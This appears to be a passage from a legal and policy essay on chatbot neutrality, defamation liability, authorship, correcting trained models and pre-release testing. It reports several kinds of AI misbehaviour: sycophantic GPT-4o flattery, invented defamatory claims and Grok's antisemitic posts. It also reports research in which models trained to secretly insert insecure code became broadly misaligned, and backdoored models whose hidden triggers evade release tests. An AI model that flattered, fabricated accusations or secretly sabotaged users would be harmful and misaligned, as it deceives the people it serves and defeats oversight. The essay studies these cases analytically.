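The common carrier's duty to serve everyone does apply to chatbots, because a developer has customers even though it doesn't carry other people's messages. People need telephones for work and family life, and a subscriber's opinions have nothing to do with supplying the line. The same is increasingly true of chatbots. A developer should not close a customer's account, charge her more or give her worse help because she is a socialist or opposes abortion.

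HB 20 contains a rule of this kind for platforms. Besides protecting posts, it forbids platforms from penalizing a user for a viewpoint, even one expressed elsewhere. The U.S. Supreme Court did not decide in *Moody* whether that provision is valid, because the Fifth Circuit had not focused on it.

A similar duty would protect people who want help with a lawful task. A model that proofreads flyers shouldn't stop when it learns that one is for a gun rights rally. It can refuse to explain how to build a bomb, because it would refuse anyone who asked, whatever their politics. It can also refuse to write racist propaganda if it refuses everyone, because it is then rejecting the message rather than the person.

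The Supreme Court has relied on this distinction. In 2023 it held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples, because she would be composing messages she disagreed with. The majority noted that she was willing to work for gay clients on other projects. The dissenters thought that refusing the message amounted to refusing the customers, and their objection also applies to chatbots.

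### Two letters about a rent cap

Suppose a city is about to vote on a rent cap. Priya, a tenant, has told a chatbot that she supports the cap, and Martin, a landlord, has said that he opposes it. Each might ask the chatbot for a letter to the local paper on either side. Martin, for example, may want a letter supporting the cap so he can see the best case he has to answer. The table shows how many sound arguments two imaginary models put into each letter.

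| Model and letter | Priya asks | Martin asks |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, for the cap | 5 | 5 |
| Model A, against the cap | 3 | 3 |
| Model B, for the cap | 5 | 3 |
| Model B, against the cap | 5 | 3 |

Model A is neutral towards users, because Priya and Martin get the same letter if they make the same request. But its output is slanted, because it argues better for the cap than against it. Model B's output is even, since it writes each person equally good letters for and against the cap, but it gives Martin worse help because of his opinion.

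An ordinary paired-prompt test would detect Model A but miss Model B, because the tester asks for both letters from one account and Model B's two letters would match. To detect Model B, the tester has to keep the request the same and change the information the model has about the user. OpenAI's test of political bias did part of this by wording its questions in liberal and conservative ways, which changed the apparent politics of the person asking but also changed the question.

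The dissenters' objection applies to Model A when many people use it. If 90% of people on each side ask for a letter supporting their own view, supporters of the cap get an average of 4.8 arguments and opponents get 3.2. This gap appears even though Model A's output doesn't depend on who is asking. A developer that wanted to disadvantage landlords could weaken the letters they usually request, so a developer that cares about fairness should run both kinds of test.

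The law has better reason to require only the first kind of neutrality. An official could show that Model B discriminates by comparing its answers to identical requests, without deciding whether rent caps work. To find Model A at fault, the official would have to decide that the two sides deserve equally strong letters, even though one side may have more good arguments. That decision is close to the judgment about balance that Kagan said government may not make.

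Even the rule against Model B would need care, because people want chatbots to adapt to them. If Martin's letter is shorter because he asked for short answers last week, the chatbot has done what he wanted. An investigator would have to repeat the test with users who differ only in their opinions.

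## Garcia v. Character Technologies and the question of who speaks

Someone slandered over the phone can sue the caller, but someone harmed by a chatbot's answer cannot sue the chatbot and must find someone else to hold responsible. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, the first prominent American case of this kind, the judge was not sure that the chatbot's output counted as speech.

### A mother's lawsuit in Florida

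Character.AI is an app on which people talk to AI characters, many of them designed by other users. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who had been struggling with his mental health, used it before he died by suicide in 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, alleging that the chatbot had caused his death. Her claims included negligence, wrongful death and product liability.

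Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that Garcia was trying to punish expression and that a ruling for her would violate millions of users' right to receive protected speech, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) explains that the company also compared its characters to computer-controlled characters in video games. The Supreme Court has held that video games are protected speech. Garcia replied that the app was a product and that its output was not speech.

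On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let the case go ahead. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", according to Courthouse News. They had listed protected media that a chatbot resembles, but she wanted to know how it resembles them. MTSU reported that she was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage", so a fuller record might have changed her mind. She did allow the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech, and she let Garcia pursue Google for its alleged part in developing the technology.

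No appeals court ruled on the question before the parties settled. Garcia agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its founders and Google, according to a January 7, 2026 court filing reported in Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The defendants also settled with other families. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. A trial judge's provisional doubt does not bind other courts, so the ruling has little force as precedent. Still, developers now know that a court might let a case proceed even when the alleged harm came through words.

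### Information from another provider

Section 230 is the other defence a developer might try. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". The statute defines such a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information, so a single text can have several providers.

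Suppose a father posts a YouTube video accusing a nursery of fraud. The nursery can sue him but not YouTube, because he provided the accusation. If a chatbot makes up the same accusation, its developer is at least partly responsible for creating it, so the information no longer comes only from "another" provider.

Eugene Volokh makes this argument in Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* and adds two more. Courts already deny Section 230 protection to companies that materially contribute to what makes content unlawful, and a program surely does that when it generates a false accusation from text that doesn't contain one. Section 230 also normally leaves the injured person someone to sue, at least in theory, but if it covered chatbots, a person libelled by one would have no one to sue.

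Some answers fit the statute better. If a chatbot searches the web and reproduces a newspaper's false sentence word for word, the newspaper provided the sentence. If a user types a false accusation and asks the model to fix the grammar, the user provided it. Character.AI is a mixed case, because a user may have written a character's description while the company's model generates the replies. Most answers to ordinary questions fit the statute less well than any of these, since the model generates both the claims and the wording.

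### False accusations and what the company knew

Even if Section 230 does not bar the suit, a defamation plaintiff in the United States must show fault. Public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. When the defendant is a company, they must show that the people responsible for the publication had that state of mind, which is difficult when no employee wrote or read the statement.

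Mark Walters, a radio host, lost a case of this kind against OpenAI in Georgia in May 2025. In response to a journalist, ChatGPT had generated a false claim that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The court found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have believed the claim, partly because OpenAI warned users about errors. Walters argued that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing it could generate false information. But he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular answer would probably be false.

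Robby Starbuck, who campaigns against companies' diversity programmes, has got further. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that he first sued Meta, whose chatbot had falsely said he took part in the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. He and Meta settled in August 2025. Two months later he sued Google over 22 statements, including invented criminal convictions and accusations of sexual assault. Google does not claim that the statements are true.

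In July 2026, Delaware judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. She pointed out that the Georgia court had ruled for OpenAI only after both sides had gathered evidence. Starbuck says he wrote to Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025, and all 22 statements date from August 14 or later. If the right people at Google read those letters and did nothing, he may be able to prove actual malice.

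His other evidence is weaker. He alleges that Google's AI gave false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google deliberately engineered the AI to damage political opponents, but both claims come from the chatbot, which could have invented them just as it can invent a criminal record. Adams accepted the claims only as possible, which was enough at this stage because Delaware's rules for starting a case are unusually permissive, as the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You* (2026) notes. She also did not decide whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google had conceded that it can for the purposes of its motion.

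Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, lost customers in late 2024. According to PPC Land, the customers said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a state lawsuit over deceptive sales, but the state had never sued it. Wolf River claims $24.7 million in damages for that year. In January 2026 a federal judge sent its case against Google back to state court because Google had asked too late to move it, The Volokh Conspiracy reported. If the court treats Wolf River as a private business rather than a public figure, the company may need to prove only negligence. That standard would suit AI cases better because lawyers could examine how carefully Google designed and tested the system, instead of searching for an employee who knew about the false statement.

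James Keene, a former FBI operative, says he complained to Google in May 2025 about AI summaries that described him as serving a life sentence. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that his amended complaint alleges the summaries still contained false claims about him in September 2026, and that Google had privately apologized for an "unknown error". He has yet to prove any of this, though a judge has let part of the case proceed. If he is right, Google knew about the problem for more than a year and failed to fix it.

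### Google's own words in Munich

A German court has gone further than any of these American judges. Two Munich publishing companies found that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, linked them to scams and "subscription traps". The Regional Court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop or face fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. The judges disagreed because the summary opened with the answer "Yes", listed the features of the supposed scam and included advice for readers. None of the linked pages connected the publishers to the disreputable companies the summary named, so the claim originated in the summary. Only Google could influence the algorithms behind the summary, and it could have compared the text with its sources. The judges also saw the gap that worries Volokh,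 since the publishers could not sue the linked websites for a claim those websites had never made.

Readers' ability to check the links did not help Google either. The judges reasoned that the summary would lose much of its value if readers had to check every source themselves.

*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) aptly describes the court's theory as "authorship rather than retrieval". The publishers did not have to prove that anyone at Google was at fault, because German law allows an order to stop an interference without proof of fault. An American plaintiff who wants damages has a harder task. The ruling is provisional, and Google said in June that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling*). Germany's Federal Court of Justice is due to consider a related question in a case from Hamm.

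### Four accounts of who is speaking

On the first account, the developer speaks through the model. Volokh and the Munich judges take this view for liability purposes. But nobody at the company wrote, read or believed the words. One of the statements Starbuck sued over is that he shot a man in the leg, and it is hard to call this Google's opinion of him.

Another possibility is that the user speaks and the model is a tool, like a word processor. FIRE, a free-speech organization, comes close to this view in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), which calls AI a "tool for communication, information retrieval, and knowledge creation". The view works well for a father who has his letter to the school board translated, but badly for people who ask about something they don't know. If users wrote the answers they get, Wolf River's customers would have libelled the company to themselves.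 In the Munich case, Google's software had even suggested adding the word "scam" to the search.

The third account relies on the audience's rights and doesn't require a speaker. Character Technologies used it when it invoked its users' right to receive speech. The approach has precedent in a 1965 case, in which the Supreme Court struck down a restriction on mail containing foreign communist propaganda because of the rights of the Americans who wanted to read it, whatever rights the foreign senders had. But *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, questions what role a company has under the First Amendment if it doesn't claim to be the publisher. The strongest objection is that having a right to receive answers doesn't mean giving up a remedy when those answers cause harm. In Garcia's case, the company was invoking its users' rights to defend itself against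 a user's family.

Garcia's lawyers defended a fourth account, that the output isn't speech at all, and Conway declined to rule it out. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued in *Is Chatbot Output Speech* (2025) that Conway's ruling "misses the mark". A serious objection to this account is that if a chatbot's answers had no protection, a state could forbid chatbots to criticize the governor, and people who wanted to read that criticism would have no constitutional grounds to object.

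Much of the disagreement comes from using one theory to decide both whether the government may suppress a model's output and who is responsible for the harm it causes, which are separate questions. Readers' rights are a good reason to limit censorship even if nobody at the company meant what the model wrote. But the company also controls the model, which is a good reason to hold it responsible whether or not the output counts as its speech. Speech protection can coexist with liability, since a newspaper has strong constitutional protection and still pays damages when it libels someone.

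### Answering for words that nobody chose

An author in the ordinary sense chooses the words and can explain their purpose, whereas a developer sets only a model's general tendencies. Users can also heavily influence a conversation, and Google suggests that manipulative questions produced Starbuck's "confession". A model can even develop behaviour that nobody chose, such as a habit of flattery it picks up because training rewarded replies that people liked.

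All this counts against treating every answer as the developer's opinion, but it does much less to excuse the developer from responsibility for those answers. Employers are often liable for what their staff tell customers, even if no manager heard the conversation. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal applied similar reasoning to Air Canada, whose website chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about a refund. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal rejected this. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), argue that letting businesses blame faulty AI would be "a massive handout to companies". A company that could disown its chatbot's mistakes would have less reason to prevent them.

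The comparison with employees also has a limit. A customer can sometimes sue the employee as well as the employer, and the employee can explain what he was thinking. A model has no money to pay damages, and its account of its own motives is unreliable, as Starbuck's case shows. The company therefore bears more of the responsibility than an employer would, although it knows less about why the model said what it did.

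Before anyone reports that a model has invented a conviction, the fair question is whether the developer took reasonable care to make inventions rare. After a report, people at the company know about the specific falsehood, even though none of them wrote it. If they then fail to take prompt and reasonable steps to address it, they have decided to tolerate it, and Volokh argues that the company could be liable even under the actual malice standard.

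### One answer in layers

Dividing an answer into layers is more accurate than attributing it to a single author. The developer's authorship is strongest where its staff wrote an explicit rule, weaker where they deliberately trained a general tendency, and weaker still where a tendency emerged unintentionally. Text the model found in a search and the user's instructions have their own authors.

Suppose Dana, a shopkeeper, asks a chatbot whether her town should close its high street to cars. She says she opposes the plan and wants a short answer. The chatbot searches the web and replies in five sentences, the last of which is false.

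| Sentence | Where it came from | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| "I won't tell you which side to take." | A rule in the behaviour specification | The developer, fully |
| "You've clearly thought hard about this." | A habit of flattery that nobody intended | The developer, once it knew or should have tested for it |
| "Shops lost 8% of their sales during last year's trial." | A local newspaper | The newspaper for the figure, the developer for choosing it and copying it correctly |
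| "Most towns that closed streets gained shoppers." | The training text, and post-training to report what evidence generally shows | The developer for the data and the training, but hardly for the wording |
| "Councillor Reed, who proposed the plan, owns the car park next door." | Nowhere; the model invented it | The developer for reasonable precautions, and for a correction once Reed complains |

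Dana is also partly responsible for what the chatbot wrote. She asked for a short answer, so if the model left out a qualification about the trial, that is partly her doing. If she had asked for a leaflet against the plan, she would have been responsible for its one-sidedness. If she prints the claim about Reed, he can sue her too. Other businesses can also influence the model's answers. A motorists' club that offers the chatbot on its website might write a system prompt telling the model to oppose road closures, and the club would then be responsible for that slant.

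Less authorship does not mean less responsibility. The sentence about Reed has no author, yet it does him the most harm, and only Dana and the developer can stop the model from repeating it. The developer's obligations also differ from sentence to sentence. It should be able to give a reason for the first, because somebody decided on it. It should measure the model's habit of flattery and try to train it away, rather than give a reason for it.

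### Whose view it is

If the town's residents complain that Facebook is full of posts against the closure, Facebook can reply that shopkeepers wrote them. It still has to defend how it ranks and removes posts, which the Supreme Court treated in *Moody* as the platform's own expression. But the opinions in the posts belong to identifiable people, and residents who disagree can argue with them.

If residents complain instead that a chatbot favours the closure, its developer can't attribute that view to a shopkeeper. It can't attribute it to Dana either, because she told the model she was against the plan. It could blame the training text, but it selected that text and decided what further training to do. The developer can honestly attribute a view to the user only when the user supplied it, as when the model writes a leaflet to order or translates a letter. It can't do so for most questions,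 where people want information or advice.

A newspaper in the same position could say that the view was its own, and readers would understand the editorial page as the owner's opinion. Developers mostly don't want to claim a model's views, and OpenAI's bias test marked models down for presenting opinions as their own. A developer is therefore answerable for leanings that it can't attribute to its users and doesn't claim to hold.

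This makes it more pressing to ask who decides a model's values than who decides a platform's rules. People who dislike a platform's rules are objecting to how a company treats other people's views, whereas a model's leanings reach millions of private conversations with no other speaker behind them. People who dislike those leanings can therefore reasonably expect the developer to explain how they arose and whether it means to keep them. The developer can do this fairly easily for a written rule, but it has to discover a habit that nobody chose before it can explain it.

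## Correcting a trained model: the GPT-4o and Grok episodes of 2025

A developer that discovers unintended behavior in a model also has to correct it, which is much harder than removing a post. If a YouTube moderator takes down a video, the other videos don't change, and the moderator can restore the video if the decision was wrong. A model has no stored list of answers from which a developer could delete one, and retraining it to fix one answer may change others.

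In 2025 OpenAI and xAI each had to correct a popular chatbot quickly, and both companies explained publicly what they thought had gone wrong.

### A weekend of flattery

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had about 500 million users at the time, as Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* notes.

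The cause lay in post-training, when OpenAI scores the model's answers on several "reward signals" to decide which to encourage. These signals include whether an answer is correct, follows OpenAI's behaviour specification and pleases users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

A small shift in the weight of each signal can change which answer wins. Suppose a man says he is about to put his savings into a café. A frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 3 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If only the main signal counts, the frank answer wins by 8 to 6. If user approval makes up 30% of the total, the flattering answer wins by 6.9 to 6.5, and training pushes the model towards flattery in general.

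OpenAI believes something like this happened. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past chats and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but together they seem to have weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI called this an early assessment, so it is uncertain how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed.

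OpenAI's tests before release missed the flattery. Its behaviour specification discouraged flattery, but no release test checked for it. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But OpenAI judged that trial partly by thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of feedback that had probably helped cause the flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat personality problems as a reason to block a release.

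By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. The rollback replaced the whole model instead of removing the flattery from the new one, so users presumably also lost whatever the update had improved.

### Sixteen hours of Grok

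Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, that also replies publicly to posts on X (formerly Twitter). In July 2025 it posted antisemitic comments there and invoked Hitler. xAI traced this to a code change at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 that accidentally brought back old instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the change was live for 16 hours before the company paused Grok's replies.

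xAI experimented with Grok's instructions and narrowed the cause to three lines, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. The last two were probably harmless in most conversations, but in a thread full of hate speech they led Grok to join in.

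xAI removed the old code and published Grok's new system prompt. It also deleted the offensive posts and said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", as Wccftech reported.

That may be true of the trigger, but it understates the model's role. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) found that xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. She concluded that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed too. An instruction to match the tone of a thread leads to praise for Hitler only if the weights allow it, and a differently trained model might have refused. Giving the same three lines to other companies' models would be one way to test this. Deleting the lines from Grok's instructions stopped the behaviour but did not show whether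 the weights also needed correcting.

### What each remedy can reach

A developer can intervene at several layers. The times below are rough estimates, except for the one day OpenAI took to restore the old GPT-4o.

| What the developer changes | Time needed | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| One public answer, such as a Grok post | Minutes | Nothing |
| The output filter | Hours, once someone knows what to block | Harmless answers that look similar |
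| The system prompt | Hours | Potentially every conversation |
| The whole model, for an earlier version | About a day | Everything the update had altered |
| Post-training | Weeks or months | Possibly answers on any subject |
| Pre-training text | Months, often until the next model | Potentially the whole model |

Deleting an answer is fast and precise, but xAI could do it only because Grok had posted in public. Removing a public post protects everyone who hasn't seen it yet, whereas a private answer usually has one reader, who has already read it. If ChatGPT encouraged a woman on Saturday to send her boss an angry resignation letter, restoring the old model on Monday didn't help her.

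Changing the system prompt is nearly as fast but much less precise. OpenAI used it to reduce a problem in the weights overnight, but at xAI a few lines of instructions caused a problem. Restoring an earlier version is more reliable because the developer already knows how the old model behaves, but it works only if the fault is new. If every released version has the same leaning, the developer has to train the model further.

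### Why small edits spread

Further training can have effects far from its target. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o additional training on 6,000 programming tasks. In each, a user asked for help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. As expected, the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time in tests.

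The researchers then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model graded the answers for harm, and about 20% were what the researchers call misaligned. Some of these contained claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology, or plainly harmful or illegal advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. After the same kind of training, the rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a newer model, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

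Comparison models helped narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model responded to the intention the examples implied, and learned to act like an assistant that secretly harms the people it is helping, a role that extends well beyond code.

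Later research supports this explanation. Several groups found patterns of activity inside models that seem to drive many kinds of harmful behaviour. One group found that training on insecure code strengthened a "toxic persona" pattern, which then became active on unrelated questions. Suppressing such patterns can substantially reduce the harmful answers, as can a modest amount of further training on good examples, even from a different field. A repair can therefore spread as a fault can, which helps developers but makes it no easier to change a single answer.

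These experiments don't show that every correction goes wrong. Few developers would train a model on thousands of examples of sabotage, and Betley and colleagues accept that their questions may not predict harm in practical use. Training a model to flatter people less could well have no other effect. But the results surprised even specialists, so a developer can't assume that a narrow change affects only the behavior it targets, and has to test the model on other subjects too.

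Filtering training data is also less reliable than deleting offensive posts, because a model may pick up a harmful trait even after the developer removes every suspicious example. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a model made harmful by training on insecure code generated sequences of numbers. The researchers discarded every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666 or 187 (the section of California's penal code on murder). Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

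### State media in the training text

The researchers in those experiments knew what they had put into the model, but developers also inherit influences from text that other people wrote for their own purposes. For *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues searched a large public collection of training text for passages matching news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

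To see how such text affects a model, they trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, further on it. After 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. After 64,000, it described China as a democracy when asked whether the country was an autocracy, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*. The original model had called it an autocracy.

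The researchers couldn't retrain commercial models in this way, so they asked them the same questions in Chinese and in English. Human raters, who did not know which answer came from which language, found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models described the governments of countries with less press freedom more favourably in the local language than in English. Messing, one of the researchers, has since repeated the main tests on current models. He found a correlation of -0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers, and every model still described China more favourably in Chinese.

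The Llama experiment is the best evidence that state media can cause a slant, but that model received the articles in one concentrated dose, whereas a commercial developer's training data mixes them with vast amounts of other text. The comparisons between languages test the products people use, but they can't isolate the cause, because people who write in Chinese may simply think better of China than people who write in English do. Together, the studies make it likely that state media influences commercial models, but they don't show how much. As Osmonbekov points out, they also don't show that Beijing set out to manipulate the models.

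A platform can label a state broadcaster's posts or close its account. Once a model has learned from the broadcaster's articles, their influence is spread through the weights, and nothing in an answer shows which sources shaped it. Presumably nobody at OpenAI decided that ChatGPT should be more favorable to Beijing when it answers in Chinese, but the company is still the one that can change this.

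OpenAI could remove matching documents before it trains its next model, but the same phrases turn up on ordinary websites. It could instead use post-training to make the answers in different languages agree, and check the result by asking each question in two languages. Someone would still have to decide which answer was accurate. The English answer is an obvious standard for an American company, but people who write in English have their own biases about China.

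### China's tests before release

A government can shape models this way without regulating their developers, as Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses* notes. China also regulates its own developers directly. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before releasing a chatbot that could influence public opinion. Pan and Xu (2026) report in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that 238 services completed the filing in 2024.

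The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard that took effect on November 1, 2025, sets out the tests. It lists 31 risks. Eight come under "socialist core values", including inciting subversion and harming the national image as well as promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine concern discrimination. The rest include breaches of privacy, defamation and, for services such as medical advice, gross inaccuracy.

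| Test | Size of question bank | Questions drawn | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

In the first test, people check one sample of at least 1,000 answers, and software checks another. Both check what the model itself writes, before any filter alters it, so a company can't pass by blocking an unsafe model's bad answers. Companies must also reject any source of training text if more than 5% of a sample from it is "illegal and unhealthy", and reassess the model after important updates.

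The 90% pass mark allows 100 bad answers in 1,000, but the failure rate in ordinary use should be much lower, because the bank has to cover every listed risk, with at least 50 questions on each of the political and discriminatory ones. The third test must include questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a model has to discuss these subjects acceptably and would fail if it declined to discuss politics at all. The standard's English translators doubt whether China can enforce its stricter requirements, given how fiercely its AI companies compete and how quickly they release models.

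### What Chinese models refuse to answer

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. They drew the questions from human rights reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events the Chinese government had censored on social media. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese model BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8% of the time, although Osmonbekov reports that American models decline some requests to criticize foreign rulers.

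Some of the Chinese models' answers were worse than refusals, because a reader who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing. One answer described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology.

Pan and Xu consider whether Chinese training text could explain the gap. If it did, the models should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, which refused least of the Chinese models, was the only one whose tested version came out before the 2023 rules took effect. These findings fit the view that the rules caused the refusals, though ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its openness. Pan and Xu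 say their comparison can't prove the cause. They tested models from 2023 and early 2025, so the results don't show the effect of the current standard.

### Press licensing or product testing

Until 1695, English law required printers to submit each finished text to a licenser, who decided whether it could be published. China's assessors can't read a model's answers in advance because the model hasn't produced them yet. Instead, they sample how the model behaves, compare the results with a pass mark, and repeat the test after a major change. This is similar to crash-testing cars, which people don't usually regard as censorship.

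China's tests resemble press licensing because a truthful and careful answer could fail some of them. An accurate account of why Liu Xiaobo went to prison, for example, could easily fail on the national image. This is less likely on privacy, where it is hard to see why a good chatbot would ever need to reveal a stranger's medical records. The system therefore has the procedure of a product test and, for some of the 31 risks, the purpose of a press licence. In one way it goes further than the old licensers did. They could stop a book, but its author could still write another, whereas a developer that trains a model to pass the tests may remove the model's tendency to write such things for anyone.

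The procedure could be useful without those criteria, because a developer can set its own pass marks for flattery, invented facts or unequal treatment of mirrored requests. OpenAI's promise to block releases over personality problems is a step toward this.

Even good tests find only the problems that testers think to look for. OpenAI was already testing its models before release when it approved the flattering GPT-4o. Flattery isn't among China's 31 risks either. If xAI is right about Grok, testing the model without its instructions would also have missed that problem. Betley and colleagues produced models that misbehave only when the user's message contains a particular trigger, such as a certain word. Under China's standard, companies are supposed to check for hidden triggers like these, but such a model would still pass if the test questions didn't include its trigger.

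### Fixes that resemble moderation

People who favour the comparison with moderation can fairly answer that the weights are only part of the product people use, which also has a system prompt and filters that the company can change overnight. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the rules are written as a prompt, changing them can be as simple as editing a sentence.

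Neumann and colleagues are writing about models that moderate other people's posts, but their reservations also apply to chatbots. A model may not follow its instructions reliably, and users can word their messages to get around them. When a business builds on another company's model, that company's instructions also take priority over the business's prompt if the two conflict. Neumann and colleagues conclude that companies need to test what a prompt does, and that even tested prompts can't guarantee how a model will behave.

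Filtering a chatbot's answers most resembles content moderation when the problem is a specific falsehood. Suppose Councillor Reed complains that a chatbot keeps telling people he owns a local car park. The developer can block answers that link him to the car park, much as a platform removes a reported post. The filter also has to catch answers that call him "the man who profits from the parking", and let through an article explaining that the rumour is false. This is difficult, but a developer can get such a filter mostly working in days.

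Flattery is much harder to filter because it is a matter of tone, and the same warm sentence may be deserved in one conversation and harmful in another. A filter also can't add what an answer leaves out. If a model describes Chinese politics without mentioning censorship, the filter has no offending sentence to block.

None of this helps once people have downloaded a model's weights. Whoever runs the copy chooses its system prompt and filters, and the developer can't take the copy back. China's standard partly deals with this for models that run on a phone or other device. It requires companies to send new keyword lists and security fixes whenever the device connects to the internet, but it can do little about a copy that someone has downloaded to their own computer.

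A company could, with difficulty, meet a legal deadline of a few days to stop a chatbot on its own servers from repeating a reported falsehood. The same deadline for correcting a political leaning would mostly lead companies to write system prompts hastily, which is risky because three lines in a system prompt were enough to cause Grok's sixteen-hour episode.

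## Content moderation as systems management and the published rules for AI behaviour

A company whose model answers billions of messages can't review each answer, just as a large platform can't review each post. Evelyn Douek, who teaches law at Stanford, thinks critics should stop judging platforms as if they could. Her argument is about managing a system that is certain to make mistakes, so it applies to AI models better than most content moderation ideas do.

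### The ban on mask advertisements

On March 6, 2020, Facebook banned advertisements for medical face masks to stop people from exploiting the pandemic. A month later, its automated filters were blocking volunteers who sewed masks for hospital staff, while scammers' mask ads were still getting through. Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*, treats such errors as normal in content moderation. Better technology can reduce both kinds of mistake, but with any given technology, a company can usually block fewer volunteers only by letting more scammers through, and vice versa.

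In the last quarter of 2020, Facebook acted on more than 105 million pieces of content, or about 1.1 million a day, excluding spam and fake accounts. If it got 99% of those decisions right, it still made about 11,000 mistakes a day. Because platforms will always make mistakes, Douek would rather ask how many are acceptable and which kind the company should prefer.

How strict moderation should be depends on the stakes. When Facebook has feared unrest, it has at times slowed the spread of posts and removed inflammatory ones more readily, knowing that it would lose more harmless posts, as Douek told Hendrix (2022) in *The Sunday Show*. Stricter moderation is not always better, even for images of child abuse. The internet company Cloudflare offers its customers a tool that detects known abuse images. It worried that too loose a match would overwhelm investigators with innocent pictures, and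 it let each customer choose the threshold.

Douek recognises that companies may use the inevitability of error as an excuse. In 2020 Facebook failed to remove a militia's event that told people to bring weapons to a protest in Kenosha, Wisconsin. Mark Zuckerberg called this an "operational mistake". It later emerged that users had reported the event 455 times, accounting for 66% of all event reports that day. Without those figures, the failure could have passed for bad luck. Accepting error therefore makes sense only if outsiders can find out the error rates.

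### Decisions made before anyone posts

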